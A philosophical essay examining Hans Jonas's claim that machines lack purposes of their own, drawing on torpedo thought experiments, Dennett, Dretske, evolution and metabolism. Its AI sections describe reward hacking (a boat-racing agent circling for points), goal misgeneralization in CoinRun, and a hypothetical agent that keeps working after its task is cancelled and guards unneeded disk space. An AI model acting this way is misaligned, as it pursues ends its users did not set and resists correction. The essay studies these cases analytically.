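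*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) challenges the demand by arguing that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries and that the choice between them is arbitrary. The pilot's boundary could include the diving suit or exclude the bacteria in the pilot's gut. Jonas has a fair answer to the diving suit example, because the pilot's body heals its skin but doesn't repair a tear in the suit. Its own activity therefore favours one boundary over the other, whatever an observer prefers. The torpedo's activity doesn't mark the hull as its boundary in this way, because its feedback loop runs through the water to the ship and back.

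Firms and other groups are a harder case for Jonas. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), people form a group agent when, among other things, they are organized so that the group can act flexibly as its goals require and can make and keep commitments. Such a group can pursue something that most of its members oppose. Suppose a company will build a factory only if demand is high and costs are low. One of its three directors believes both, another believes only that demand is high, and the third believes only that costs are low. Two of the three therefore oppose building the factory. But a majority accepts each condition, so if the board votes on the conditions separately, the company will build it.

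A company has no metabolism, and its boundary is a legal one. If it really has the purpose of building the factory, then something other than a single organism can have a purpose. But a company consists of organisms, and if they all left, nobody would build anything. Jonas could reply that the company's purposes depend indirectly on theirs. This would preserve his view of machines, but he would have to admit that a whole can have a purpose without the kind of identity he requires.

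### The pilot who walks away

In the Second World War, Italian divers rode slow torpedoes into enemy harbours, fixed the warhead under a ship and tried to get away. The Japanese Kaiten was a suicide torpedo whose pilot had no practical way out. It would be strange if the Italian crews had purposes of their own and the Kaiten pilots didn't, or if a Kaiten and its pilot became one purposive being when the hatch closed. So Jonas's test has to be what the pilot and the torpedo would each be without the other, not whether the pilot can physically leave. The pilot would still be someone with purposes, but the torpedo would be a tube full of fuel and explosive.

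A pilot who climbs out of the torpedo does not necessarily keep the purpose of sinking the ship. Someone who was steering out of duty or fear may give up the attack and keep only those deeper motives.

Even so, the test is less decisive than it looks. If surgeons could move the pilot's brain into another body, the purpose would presumably go with the brain, and the old body would be left without one. By Jonas's reasoning about the torpedo, the pilot's brain and old body had therefore never been one purposive being, a conclusion he would certainly reject. He could sensibly reply that a brain can't live without a body, whereas a pilot can live without a torpedo. But that reply changes the test from whether the part with the purpose can be separated to whether that part is a complete living thing.

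### Replacing the pilot

Jonas claims that replacing the pilot with a mechanism cannot give the whole torpedo a purpose, and this seems to follow almost by arithmetic. The hull, motor and rudder had no purpose while the pilot was on board. The engineer removes the pilot, the only thing on board with a purpose, and adds a mechanism that has none, so the torpedo should have none either.

This argument would be convincing if the engineer had replaced the pilot with a sandbag, since the torpedo would then run straight on and probably miss. But the device does the pilot's steering, which Rosenblueth and colleagues took as the mark of purpose. Calling it a purposeless link assumes that steering is not enough for purpose, which is the point in dispute. A whole can also have a purpose that its parts lack. Neurons have no purpose of drinking, but they make up a person who does, so a purposeless link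 might in principle complete a purposive whole. Jonas can rule this out only by going back to his demand for identity.

Replacing the pilot gradually makes the difficulty clearer. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's brain cells, a few at a time, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the cells did. A pilot altered this way would steer the same way and say the same things about the mission throughout. If an artificial controller cannot have a purpose, the pilot's purpose must disappear at some stage. It would be odd if it vanished when one particular cell out of some 86 billion was replaced. It might fade gradually, but then the pilot would go on sincerely stating an intention that was already partly gone.

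Jonas could reply that the pilot with a brain full of chips still has purposes because his living body still needs air and food. Chips can do the steering for a being that has purposes for other reasons. Jonas could even agree with a remark by Rosenblueth and colleagues that the best model of a cat would be another cat, and that a laboratory might make one as well as a mother cat could. On his view, a synthetic cat that lived and ate would also have purposes.

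This seems to be the best answer available to Jonas, but it makes replacing the torpedo's pilot with a mechanism nearly irrelevant. On this view, the automatic torpedo lacks purpose because nothing in it is alive, which would be true even if it had never had a pilot. The thought experiment makes the conclusion vivid, but the support for it comes from a claim about life and need.

### The commander's standpoint

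Jonas also considers the commander who sends out the torpedo. To the commander, a pilot and a homing device are interchangeable means of sinking the ship if they hit equally often. Jonas thinks cyberneticians describe purposeful behaviour from the same standpoint, and that this is why they attribute the same purpose to both.

Three years earlier, Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* had used nearly the same comparison, a car chasing a man, to support the opposite view. Wiener's wartime predictor had also relied only on outside observation, and would have made the same forecast for an autopilot with the pilot's habits.

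The comparison is a serious problem for a behavioural definition of purpose, because if the pilot has a purpose that the device lacks, and the two behave alike, then purpose cannot consist in the behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged that their method omits an object's inner organization. They called this omission "fundamental" to the method, and said that a study of that organization "reveals deep differences" between machines and organisms, such as metal and vacuum tubes versus proteins. They thought that whether machines and organisms should always be studied by the same methods depended on whether one group had some qualitatively distinct characteristic that the other lacked. They wrote that none had appeared so far, whereas Jonas claims that one had always been present.

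The commander can't tell the pilot from the device, but that doesn't show that the device has no purpose. The two would look alike to him whether both had purposes or only the pilot did. To conclude from the commander's standpoint that the device has no purpose, Jonas has to know already that it lacks what the pilot has.

The pilot and the homing device are also interchangeable only when the mission goes to plan. A pilot might refuse the order, surrender, or turn back on hearing that the war was over. If the rudder were reversed, a pilot with enough time would notice and steer the other way, which the homing device cannot do. A commander who watched for such differences could tell which was steering without opening the hatch. The argument is therefore much stronger against a definition based only on how the torpedo reaches its target, like the one from 1943, than against later definitions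 based on how a system would behave if its actions had different effects.

### Behaving "as if"

Jonas thinks the automatic torpedo behaves as if it had a purpose, and he doesn't deny that this way of talking is useful. A captain who thinks "it wants to hit us" will turn the ship at the right moment and do better than one who tries to work out the torpedo's voltages.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett later built a theory on this kind of usefulness. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat a thing as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what they make reasonable. For Dennett, if the predictions succeed reliably and over a wide range of cases, there is no deeper fact about whether the thing "really" has the desires. On that view, the "as if" in Jonas's conclusion marks only a difference of degree between the torpedo and the pilot, in how rich the predictions about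 them are. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* argues against Dennett's view on the ground that an account of agency should explain how an action starts.

Jonas needs some fact that makes the pilot's purpose more than a useful description. The captain's predictions can't provide it, because they work for both torpedoes. So Jonas's "as if" states his conclusion about the torpedo and adds no argument for it.

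### A model, its software and a user who leaves

The torpedo's pilot was the one clear candidate for having the purpose, but with an AI agent there are more candidates. Suppose that at six in the evening a user asks an agent to move a company's customer records to a new database and correct any errors on the way, then closes the laptop and goes home. The agent consists of a language model and ordinary software around it. In a common arrangement, the software keeps a text record of the task and everything done so far. At each step it sends the record to the model, the model replies with a next action, and the software carries out the action and adds the result to the record.

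One can ask of each component what it would take along if it left.

| What leaves | What goes with it | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| The user | the wish to have the records moved | it continues overnight |
| The model | dispositions from training | another model can take over |
| The software | the means of running tools | other software can take over if it gets the record |
| The text record | the instruction and the history of the work | it stops, and can resume elsewhere |

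The user easily passes Jonas's test, and is more like the commander than the pilot. The pilot has to stay for the steering to continue, but the agent keeps choosing its next steps after the user leaves, including some that the user never thought of.

The model is a poor candidate for what has the purpose. It may be serving thousands of other people at the same moment, and none of those conversations contains any trace of the customer records. The philosopher David Chalmers has considered a related question, what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarizes Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the obvious answers. The model's weights are only numbers and compute nothing until some hardware runs them. A particular piece of hardware isn't the answer either, because providers spread chats over several chips and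 can move them without the user noticing. And a provider can switch models in the middle of a conversation without seeming to destroy whatever the user is talking to.

The remaining candidate is the thread of the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people are dealing with a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, which has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. If he is right, something other than the user could take the task elsewhere. An engineer could copy the conversation's record to another building and start a different model on it, and the work would resume with the next customer.

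A sealed envelope can also carry orders from place to place, and nobody thinks it has purposes. A thread with a model running on it differs because it acts on its orders. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares such a thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting although no single machine holds it. The comparison supports the claim that a thread can be one thing over time, but it doesn't help much with purpose, because what is in the cart depends on what the shopper wants. The thread is also one thing in a looser sense than a pilot is. Two copies of it could each finish the job, and the people who wrote the software usually decide what belongs to it and when to delete it. Its identity is therefore hardly the self-made kind that Jonas asks for.

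The case is harder for Jonas if the user's purpose ends while the agent is still running. Suppose the company cancels the move at nine o'clock and the user forgets about the agent. By morning it has moved every record, though nobody wants that any more. Jonas would treat the agent like a torpedo still running after the war is over, a machine that continues as if it had a purpose when the purpose it served has ended.

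Instrumental goals can be tested. During the night, the agent may have begun to reserve disk space because the move required it. If it releases the space when told that the move is off, the goal depended on the task, and through the task on the user. If it keeps guarding the space in run after run, the user's purpose no longer explains its behavior. The next test would be to give the same record to a different model. If the guarding stopped, the tendency would have come from the original model's training, and it would be the only thing in this example that could go with that model when it was replaced.

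## Serving a purpose and having one

Jonas thought that cyberneticians confuse "serving a purpose" with "having purpose". A homing torpedo serves the purpose of the crew that fired it. An AI agent that keeps guarding disk space nobody wants is an awkward case for him, because the guarding serves nobody's purpose.

Jonas supports his distinction by remarking that when a machine misses the goal, the goal it misses is ours. A torpedo that passes behind the ship and sinks has done exactly what its battery and wiring made it do, and it has failed only with respect to the goal of the crew that fired it.

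The remark suggests an argument that a machine has no purpose of its own, because its standard of success comes from its designer and what comes from a designer is not the machine's own. Jonas has other grounds for his conclusion, but this argument deserves separate treatment because it doesn't depend on claims about life or need. If it worked, nothing designed could have a purpose of its own.

### A coin detector in Panama

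Dennett attacked a similar argument in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something or directed at it, as a belief can be about the weather or a wish can be for a drink. Dennett had offered some colleagues a simple case of error, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal slug. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied at once that the case was irrelevant because artefacts have "only derived intentionality", which comes from the people who make and use them.

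The vending machine at first seems to support both Fodor and Jonas. It contains a detector that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter. Some slugs produce the same state, and we call that a mistake. The owners could ship the detector to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a US quarter. Nothing inside the detector would change, and the quarter-balboa would produce the same state, but accepting that coin would now be correct and accepting a US quarter would be a mistake. As Dennett says, only the intentions of designers, owners and users make it a detector of one coin and not the other, so the goal this machine misses when it makes a mistake is certainly ours.

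Dennett parts company with Fodor over people. He holds that the same rules of interpretation apply to us.

### The sleeper's robot

He argues for this with a story, which he told in 1987 and again at greater length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie frozen in a capsule until 2401. Something has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for four hundred years. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there, so you build a giant robot with the capsule inside, which can move away from danger and look for energy and spare parts.

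You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers have robots too, which compete for the same energy, and yours has to judge quickly which might be good allies and which might be parasites. It will set itself subsidiary goals that you could not have foreseen, some of which may become century-long projects. Another robot may even persuade it to swap your mission for another. It is still an artefact at that point, but it acts on aims that are partly of its own making.

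If designed purposes are never a thing's own, then however far the robot drifts, the sleeper remains the source of everything it means or aims at. Dennett calls this position "client centrism" and applies it to the sleeper too. Evolution built human bodies in ways that helped genes copy themselves, so by the same reasoning a person is also a survival machine, and our purposes belong to our genes. Anyone who finds that absurd has to give up the claim that designed purposes are never a thing's own. Dennett recommends giving it up, and he grants the robot real intentionality.

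The story is a better reason to stop counting the robot's origin against it than to grant it purposes. Someone could accept that a designed thing can have purposes and still deny the robot any because it isn't alive. But the story is a serious challenge for Jonas. He cannot accept that the purpose of a thirsty person's drinking belongs to somebody else, so he has to explain how natural selection differs from a designer.

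### Is natural selection a designer?

The torpedo's purpose comes from a navy that really wants ships sunk, but neither natural selection nor genes want anything. Dennett himself puts genes' "interests" in quotation marks in *Postscript, 1994*. If nobody had our purposes before us, we can't have borrowed them.

This is a fair objection to calling human purposes derived, but it leaves Jonas with an odd view of machines. If evolution can produce beings with purposes without having any itself, it is hard to see why an engineer, who has purposes, could not. Suppose a laboratory built a body identical, down to the last molecule, to one that evolved. According to the argument from design, only the evolved body would have purposes, because nobody intended it.

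Another reply is that natural selection doesn't design, because it only eliminates. In *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas called it "a negative substitute for teleology" (quoted in Footnotes2Plato's dialogue *The Phenomenon of Life by Hans Jonas*, 2025). In that dialogue, the biologist Timothy Jackson objects that Jonas makes Darwin more mechanical than he was. Still, philosophers of biology have defended something like this negative view of selection in detail. Nanay (2006) uses it against Dennett in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*.

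Nanay takes a version of this argument from Elliott Sober. An animal has two offspring, and only one of them has a useful new trait. The one without it dies young. The other has a daughter, who has the trait because a mutation produced it in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle's death made no difference. If that is right, selection explains why animals without the trait are rare, but not why this animal has it. A programmer's design would then explain a program much better than selection explains us.

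Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain traits when it is cumulative, so that each round starts from the results of the last. In an invented example, a good eye needs two mutations, and the second occurs in one birth in a million. If ten animals in each generation are born with the first mutation, the two will occur together about once in 100,000 generations. If selection has already spread the first mutation to a million births in each generation, they will occur together about once a generation. The deaths of animals that lacked the first mutation therefore help to explain why there are eyes. Nanay does not settle the matter, and concludes only that Dennett depends on a very controversial claim. The arithmetic seems to support Neander, at least for complicated traits, and a capacity for purposes is surely complicated.

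Jonas's best answer could be that selection acts on organisms that are already trying to stay alive. Selection can make hares faster or more nervous, but on this view a hare running from a fox must already be trying to live. Stephen Talbott argues similarly in the Nature Institute's *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life* that purposive activity is what "living" means, rather than a trait that evolved at some point. If so, selection could have shaped what we pursue without being the source of our pursuing anything at all.

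This is false as a claim about selection in general. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from a virus into test tubes with the enzyme that copies it and the building blocks for new strands. They repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube, which favoured the RNA that was copied fastest. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83% of its length, since shorter strands take less time to copy. This was natural selection among molecules that had no metabolism and did nothing to maintain themselves.

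Jonas could restrict the claim to organisms. A hare must keep itself alive to reproduce, but the molecules in the test tubes did not have to keep themselves going, because the experimenters supplied everything. That seems right, and it gives him a reason to say that our purposes are our own even though selection shaped them. But the reason is that we are alive, and it would be just as good a reason if somebody had designed us.

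Shepherds bred collies over many generations to herd, and a collie at work serves the shepherd's purpose. It also plainly wants to herd. When there are no sheep, it may round up ducks or children, even though this is no use to anyone. Jonas would have to say that the collie both serves a purpose and has one, although breeders deliberately shaped it. So if he argues that a designed thing's purposes are not its own because they came from a designer, he has to limit that argument to things that aren't alive.

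### Functions that come from learning

The collie's breeders chose which dogs would have puppies, while a trainer changes an individual dog. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought this difference was decisive. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he sided with those who deny that selection explains why an individual behaves as it does. He argued that learning does explain it, and that learning can give a state inside an animal a function that nobody assigned.

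Comparing a thermostat with a young jay shows what learning adds. The thermostat's metal strip bends as the room cools, so the bend indicates the temperature. The bend also switches on the furnace, but only because an engineer saw that it indicated the temperature and wired it to the switch. In the jay, some state of the visual system responds to orange and black wings, at first without affecting what the bird eats. After the jay eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick, the same state makes it leave such butterflies alone.

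In the jay, the state gained control over feeding because of what it indicated in the bird's own experience, not because someone wired it that way. For Dretske, it thereby acquired the function of indicating nasty food, and it has that function for the jay. The bird can now make a mistake by a standard that no designer set, for instance by turning down a harmless butterfly with the same markings.

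Dennett reports Dretske saying that people could make "an artifact that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it from the moment it was made, because it would first need experience of its own.

Dennett thought this half right. He agreed that a system must be able to adjust to whatever it meets if we are to credit it with understanding, and that this ability usually shows in its recent history. But he saw no reason why an individual's own past should matter when its species' past or its engineers' foresight could have produced the same structure. The same difficulty arises with software. A company can train one controller and copy it to a thousand machines. The copies have learned nothing themselves, yet they behave just like the original, and it would be strange if the original had goals and they did not. Dretske could perhaps reply that the copies share the original's history,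 but then a history would not have to belong to the individual in the way the jay's does.

### How training produces a policy

A learned controller starts with a more or less random policy, and training changes it a little at a time. In reinforcement learning, the programmers write a rule that assigns a numerical reward when certain things happen. They also write a rule for adjusting the policy after each attempt, so that behavior that led to reward becomes more likely.

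The smallest possible case has one choice, left or right, and one adjustable number *θ*. The probability of going right is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*))

so with *θ* = 0 the program goes right half the time. Suppose that going right earns a reward of 1 and going left earns nothing. A simple rule adds (1 − *p*) to *θ* after each rewarded move and leaves it alone otherwise. After the first rewarded move *θ* is 0.5 and the program goes right 62% of the time. After the second it does so 71% of the time, and after the third 76%. The programmers wrote the reward and the rule of adjustment. They did not write "go right".

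A real controller has millions of such numbers. Its designers can read them all and still not know what it will do in a situation that never came up in training.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level. A program generated the levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a series of moves, but in training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

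In those levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same rewards, so training on reward alone could not favour one over the other. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and jumping over obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agents' skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

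The agents did pick up many coins, because a coin often lies in their path. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent had become better at not dying or getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that can distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from a malfunction. It estimates the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some goal rather than from a device following an arbitrary fixed rule. They tried it on paths through a small grid. When a policy went reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. When a policy had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. Like other behavioural tests, this one doesn't establish whose goal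 is being pursued.

There are at least three standards of success for the agent in CoinRun. The designers' standard is getting the coin, the reward's standard is whatever earns reward, and the learned standard is what the trained policy heads for. The first two match in CoinRun, but they can differ. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did.

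| What happens | Designers' standard | Reward | Learned standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches a coin at the far right | met | met | met |
| It runs past a moved coin to the end | missed | missed | met |
| It bumps into a moved coin, which ends the level | met | met | missed |
| It gets stuck halfway | missed | missed | missed |
| The boat circles in the lagoon | missed | met | met |

Jonas's remark about failure fits the agent that runs past the coin, because the agent misses our goal. But the remark leaves out that the agent also reaches, reliably and with some skill, something nobody asked it to reach. When it bumps into a coin on the way, we get what we wanted, but the agent stops short of where its policy was taking it.

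There is reason to doubt that the learned standard is more than a pattern that observers have named. The training method uses one network, the actor, to choose moves and another, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. It gave the highest value to the spot just left of the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The actor and the critic had learned different things, so "the agent's own standard" is less definite than it sounds.

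Nothing in the finished agent registers failure either. The critic's estimates guide the adjustments during training but play no part in choosing moves afterwards. If the agent gets stuck halfway along a level, its policy does not change. By contrast, a jay that goes hungry because it avoids edible butterflies may well try one again.

In another experiment, the designers' standard was unclear. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of runs, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. The agent failed if they had meant it to find lines, but succeeded if they had meant yellow things. Its behaviour is the same either way, as the coin detector's was in Panama. The learned standard does not depend on what the researchers meant, because it concerns only what the agent heads for.

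Later experiments have shown that designers can bring the learned standard closer to their own. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained by a different method turned back for a coin it had passed, where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end. The agent that turned back had kept learning in the new levels, but without any information about rewards.

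These successes are a reason not to make too much of the failure. It would be strange if an agent had a goal of its own only when its training had gone wrong. The agent that runs past the coin shows that a learned standard can differ from the designers', but the well-trained agent presumably has a learned standard too, one that happens to agree with theirs. Similarly, a child who grows up as honest as its parents hoped still has honesty as a value of its own.

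### Butlin and Fourie on trained systems

The philosopher Patrick Butlin uses Dretske's ideas to argue that some trained systems do have goals. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with correct answers. He thinks both kinds of system meet Dretske's conditions, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But a jump in CoinRun changes what the agent meets next, whereas a supervised program's label for a photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. Training can also strengthen a jump that earns nothing at the time, because it leads to the coin later. Butlin concludes that, of the two kinds, only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. In a later article, *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, he adds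 that systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may be able to act for reasons.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches the opposite verdict. Aristotle held that a natural thing, such as an oak that grows and feeds itself, has the source of its characteristic changes within itself, while an artefact does not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart someone else has to put it back together. Fourie describes the ends of AI systems as "externally imposed" through design, training and deployment. He says that maximizing a reward or serving a user is extrinsic to the system, just as being slept on is extrinsic to the bed.

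So Butlin and Fourie disagree about what training does. Butlin thinks it can give a system a goal, much as experience gave the jay one. Fourie counts training among the ways people impose their ends, and this view has some merit. The jay's lesson depended on its being sick, which was bad for the jay whatever anyone thought. The agent's lesson depended on a reward of 10 that programmers attached to a coin, and they could as easily have attached it to falling into a pit. Learning can explain how the agent came to head for one thing and not another, but the reward that steered the learning came from outside the agent.

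Nobody imposed "go right", which is a problem for Fourie. He allows for tendencies that an imposed end doesn't entail, and attributes them to accidental interactions between training, users and surroundings. Aristotle thought such accidents could look purposive without being for the sake of anything. This describes well how the agent acquired its tendency, but it describes less well what the agent does afterwards, as it reaches the end of one unfamiliar level after another. Mutations are accidents too, but neither Aristotle nor Jonas would call a hare's running an accident just because its speed began with a mutation.

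Fourie also argues that an AI system's ends do not arise from the nature of silicon or algorithms. This proves little, since thirst doesn't arise from the nature of carbon either. His stronger point is that an oak maintains its own organization, whereas people maintain the bed's. But that means the bed lacks purposes because of how it exists now. A bed that grew and mended itself would be a different case, even if it was made in a workshop.

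### What an origin in design can show

Knowing where a machine came from is still useful. If everything a torpedo does follows from what its builders wanted, a purpose of its own would explain nothing more, and Jonas is right to attribute the target to the builders. We also learn from its origin whose standard to use when we call it broken, and whom to blame if it sinks the wrong ship.

A designed thing can still have a purpose of its own, as the collie shows. But a tendency does not belong to a machine just because no designer intended it. A clock that gains ten minutes a day has departed from its maker's standard without acquiring a purpose of running fast. The CoinRun agent does more than the clock, because it reaches the end of the level despite obstacles. Even so, the fact that nobody intended its goal does not make the goal its own. For that, the learned goal has to matter to the agent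 as well as describe where the agent goes. For Jonas, only need could make it matter, and whether a thing needs anything depends on what it is now, regardless of who made it.

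## Need and concern: what Jonas says machines lack

Jonas turns to need only in the last pages of his 1953 essay, where he calls living things "creatures of need" because they must stay active to exist. A torpedo can be stored for ten years and then fired, and it remains the same torpedo throughout because it exists whether it is running or at rest. An animal that stops breathing and digesting dies, and soon no longer exists. Jonas thinks this dependence on its own activity is why anything matters to an animal.

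Jonas says machines lack need and concern, which later readers often express by saying that nothing is at stake for a machine. For Jonas, a need is an organism's dependence on something without which it would cease to exist. Concern is a living thing's interest in its own continued existence, from which its other interests grow. He holds that need brings a first trace of concern even in a seedling in dry soil, which needs water although few people would call it worried.

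### Needful freedom

In *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas argues that organisms need to keep themselves going because metabolism constantly replaces the matter they are made of. The lining of the human gut, for example, renews itself every few days, and red blood cells last about four months.

Jonas calls this relation to matter "needful freedom". The organism is free because it can replace any part of its matter and remain the same organism, and needful because it cannot stop replacing it. Dheur and Saupe (2018), in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, describe this as a "can" that is also a "must", since an organism that stopped replacing its matter would cease to exist.

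In a 1968 essay, Jonas wrote that need "obtains only where existence is unassured and identity a continual task" (quoted at length in Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020, *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*). An organism needs to renew itself, which requires matter, so it also needs a world to take that matter from.

The word "task" excludes things that merely depend on their surroundings. An ice sculpture depends on cold to exist, but it does nothing to stay cold, and it would be odd to say that a warm day is bad for it. A need in Jonas's sense is a dependence that a thing has to meet by its own activity. Philosophers now call this condition precariousness.

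### Perception, movement and emotion

In a review of *The Phenomenon of Life*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo explains how Jonas derives the abilities of animals from the gap between a need and its satisfaction. A plant's roots already touch the water they take up, but a fox that wakes up hungry may be a mile from the nearest hare and may not eat until night. Perception and movement let an animal cope with the distance, and emotion lets it cope with the delay. Desire, for example, keeps the fox hunting during the hours when it catches nothing.

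Jonas complains that cybernetics accounts for perception and movement but not emotion. A torpedo has microphones in place of ears and a rudder motor in place of muscles, connected by feedback, but nothing in the 1943 model corresponds to emotion. Jonas considers this omission fatal because perception alone gives an animal no goals. A fox may see a hare, a stone and a fence, but it chases the hare because it is hungry.

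The complaint is not very strong by itself. If emotion only keeps an animal pursuing a goal until it reaches it, a machine can use memory instead. A modern torpedo that loses its target can circle and search for it. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener also suggested that something like emotion, an "affective tone" on a scale from pain to pleasure, might strengthen or weaken whatever process was under way in the nervous system, much as a reward does in training a learned controller.

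Jonas could answer that such a signal is pleasure only if things can go well or badly for the machine itself. But that is a claim about need, so his account of emotion adds no separate argument against machines. It only describes what need becomes when an animal has to wait and search for what it needs.

### The argument in premises

Jonas does not number his steps. Reconstructed as premises, the argument is roughly this:

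1. To act for a purpose is to aim at something as good.
2. Something is good for a being only if that being needs it or cares about it.
3. A being can care only if it has an existence of its own that it could lose.
4. Machines have no such existence.
5. So machines have no purposes of their own.

The first premise goes back to Aristotle, who opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by saying that every action seems to aim at some good. Jonas uses it to distinguish the state somebody is aiming at from the state in which the motion happens to stop, a distinction he found missing in the 1943 phrase "final condition".

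The premise can cover even people who act against their own judgement, as long as it doesn't require the good to be wise or lasting. Someone who scratches a rash knows that scratching will make it worse, but it brings relief, which is a good of a kind. Rosenblueth and colleagues could instead reject the premise and say that a goal is whatever state a system's corrections lead to, good or not. By that definition, the thermostat has a goal. Jonas can accept this use of the word and reply that he means something else by "purpose", so this part of the dispute is partly verbal.

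The second premise covers two different cases. A patient in a coma needs water without caring about it at the time, while a stamp collector cares about a rare stamp without needing it. A car is not a third case, since it needs oil only because somebody wants to drive it. The car depends on oil to run but not to exist, so if the engine seizes, the car is still there and the loss is the owner's.

That reply would not work for an engine that had to run in order to exist. The collector's stamp also raises a difficulty, because Jonas has to connect caring about stamps with an existence that the collector could lose. He does this by asking why the collector cares about stamps.

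### The chain of whys

Jonas asks why the torpedo's pilot wants to hit the ship. The answer is a further aim, and we can ask why he wants that too. To invent an example, the pilot might say that the ship carries troops, that the troops would invade his country, and that his family lives there. Jonas thinks this chain of aims ends in life's concern with itself, which serves no further aim.

The same questions can be asked about the automatic torpedo. It turns left because the sound is louder on the left. It turns towards the louder side because a navy wants the ship sunk, and any further answers are also about people. Jonas's point is that none of these answers involves anything that is good for the torpedo.

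The chain from goal to survival is short and convincing for a thirsty person, who will die without water. For the pilot of a Kaiten, the Japanese suicide torpedo, the chain can't end in his own survival, because the attack requires his death. Goals that don't serve one's own survival aren't limited to humans with causes and loyalties. Off California, Bruce Robison and his colleagues watched a deep-sea octopus guard a single clutch of eggs for 53 months and never saw her eat. By the time the eggs had hatched she was gone, and octopuses normally die after brooding.

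Natural selection can explain how such behaviour evolved. Each of a mother's offspring has a one-half chance of carrying a given rare gene of hers. If she dies saving three offspring that would otherwise have died, one copy of the gene is lost with her and, on average, 3 × ½ = 1.5 copies survive in them. Other things being equal, the gene spreads. But genes have no desires, so this doesn't show that the octopus's care for her eggs is a concern for her own existence.

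Jonas might say that "life" in "life's concern with itself" means the species, or life in general. The octopus would then fit his account, but the concern would no longer belong to the being whose existence is precarious, and an octopus that served her species would start to resemble a torpedo that serves a navy.

Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux offer a better reading. They argue that in Jonas's account an organism preserves itself by constantly moving beyond its present state, not by staying the same. Jonas thought that higher aims develop out of this openness. They are answering the philosopher Paul Ricœur, who objected in 1991 that biology shows only life's interest in continuing, whereas human dignity and striving for the good require another foundation. Jonas's ethics does require more than survival. It includes both a duty to ensure that there are future people and a duty to ensure that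 they can be truly human.

This is good evidence about what Jonas believed, but it leaves open how an interest in staying alive could turn into a willingness to die. The third premise doesn't depend on an answer, because it requires only that a being that cares have an existence to lose, not that everything it cares about protect that existence. The Kaiten pilot's case refutes the claim that all purposes serve the survival of whoever has them. But he had a life to lose, so his case doesn't refute the claim that only mortal beings have purposes.

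### Organisms that exist at rest

Some organisms can exist at rest. Many tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, live in moss. When the moss dries out, they lose almost all their water and show little or no detectable metabolism. In 2014 Japanese researchers thawed moss that had been frozen for thirty years and revived two tardigrades, one of which later laid eggs. Human embryos can survive just as long in liquid nitrogen. In July 2025 an American woman gave birth to a boy from an embryo frozen in 1994.

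Taken literally, then, Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines is false. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (1998) considered similar cases, such as spores frozen for centuries. She thought they might still have some slight metabolic activity, but that it would not matter much if they had none. We already speak of suspended animation, and we don't call a spore dead if it could metabolize again in suitable conditions.

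The theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, is stricter. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living thing as a physical network of processes that keeps producing its own components and boundary. Boden points out that they allowed no interruption, because they held that a living system that stops producing itself loses its identity and dies. If the embryo's processes really stopped in 1994, then on this view the boy would have developed from something that had died and somehow come back. It seems more sensible to drop the requirement of continuous activity.

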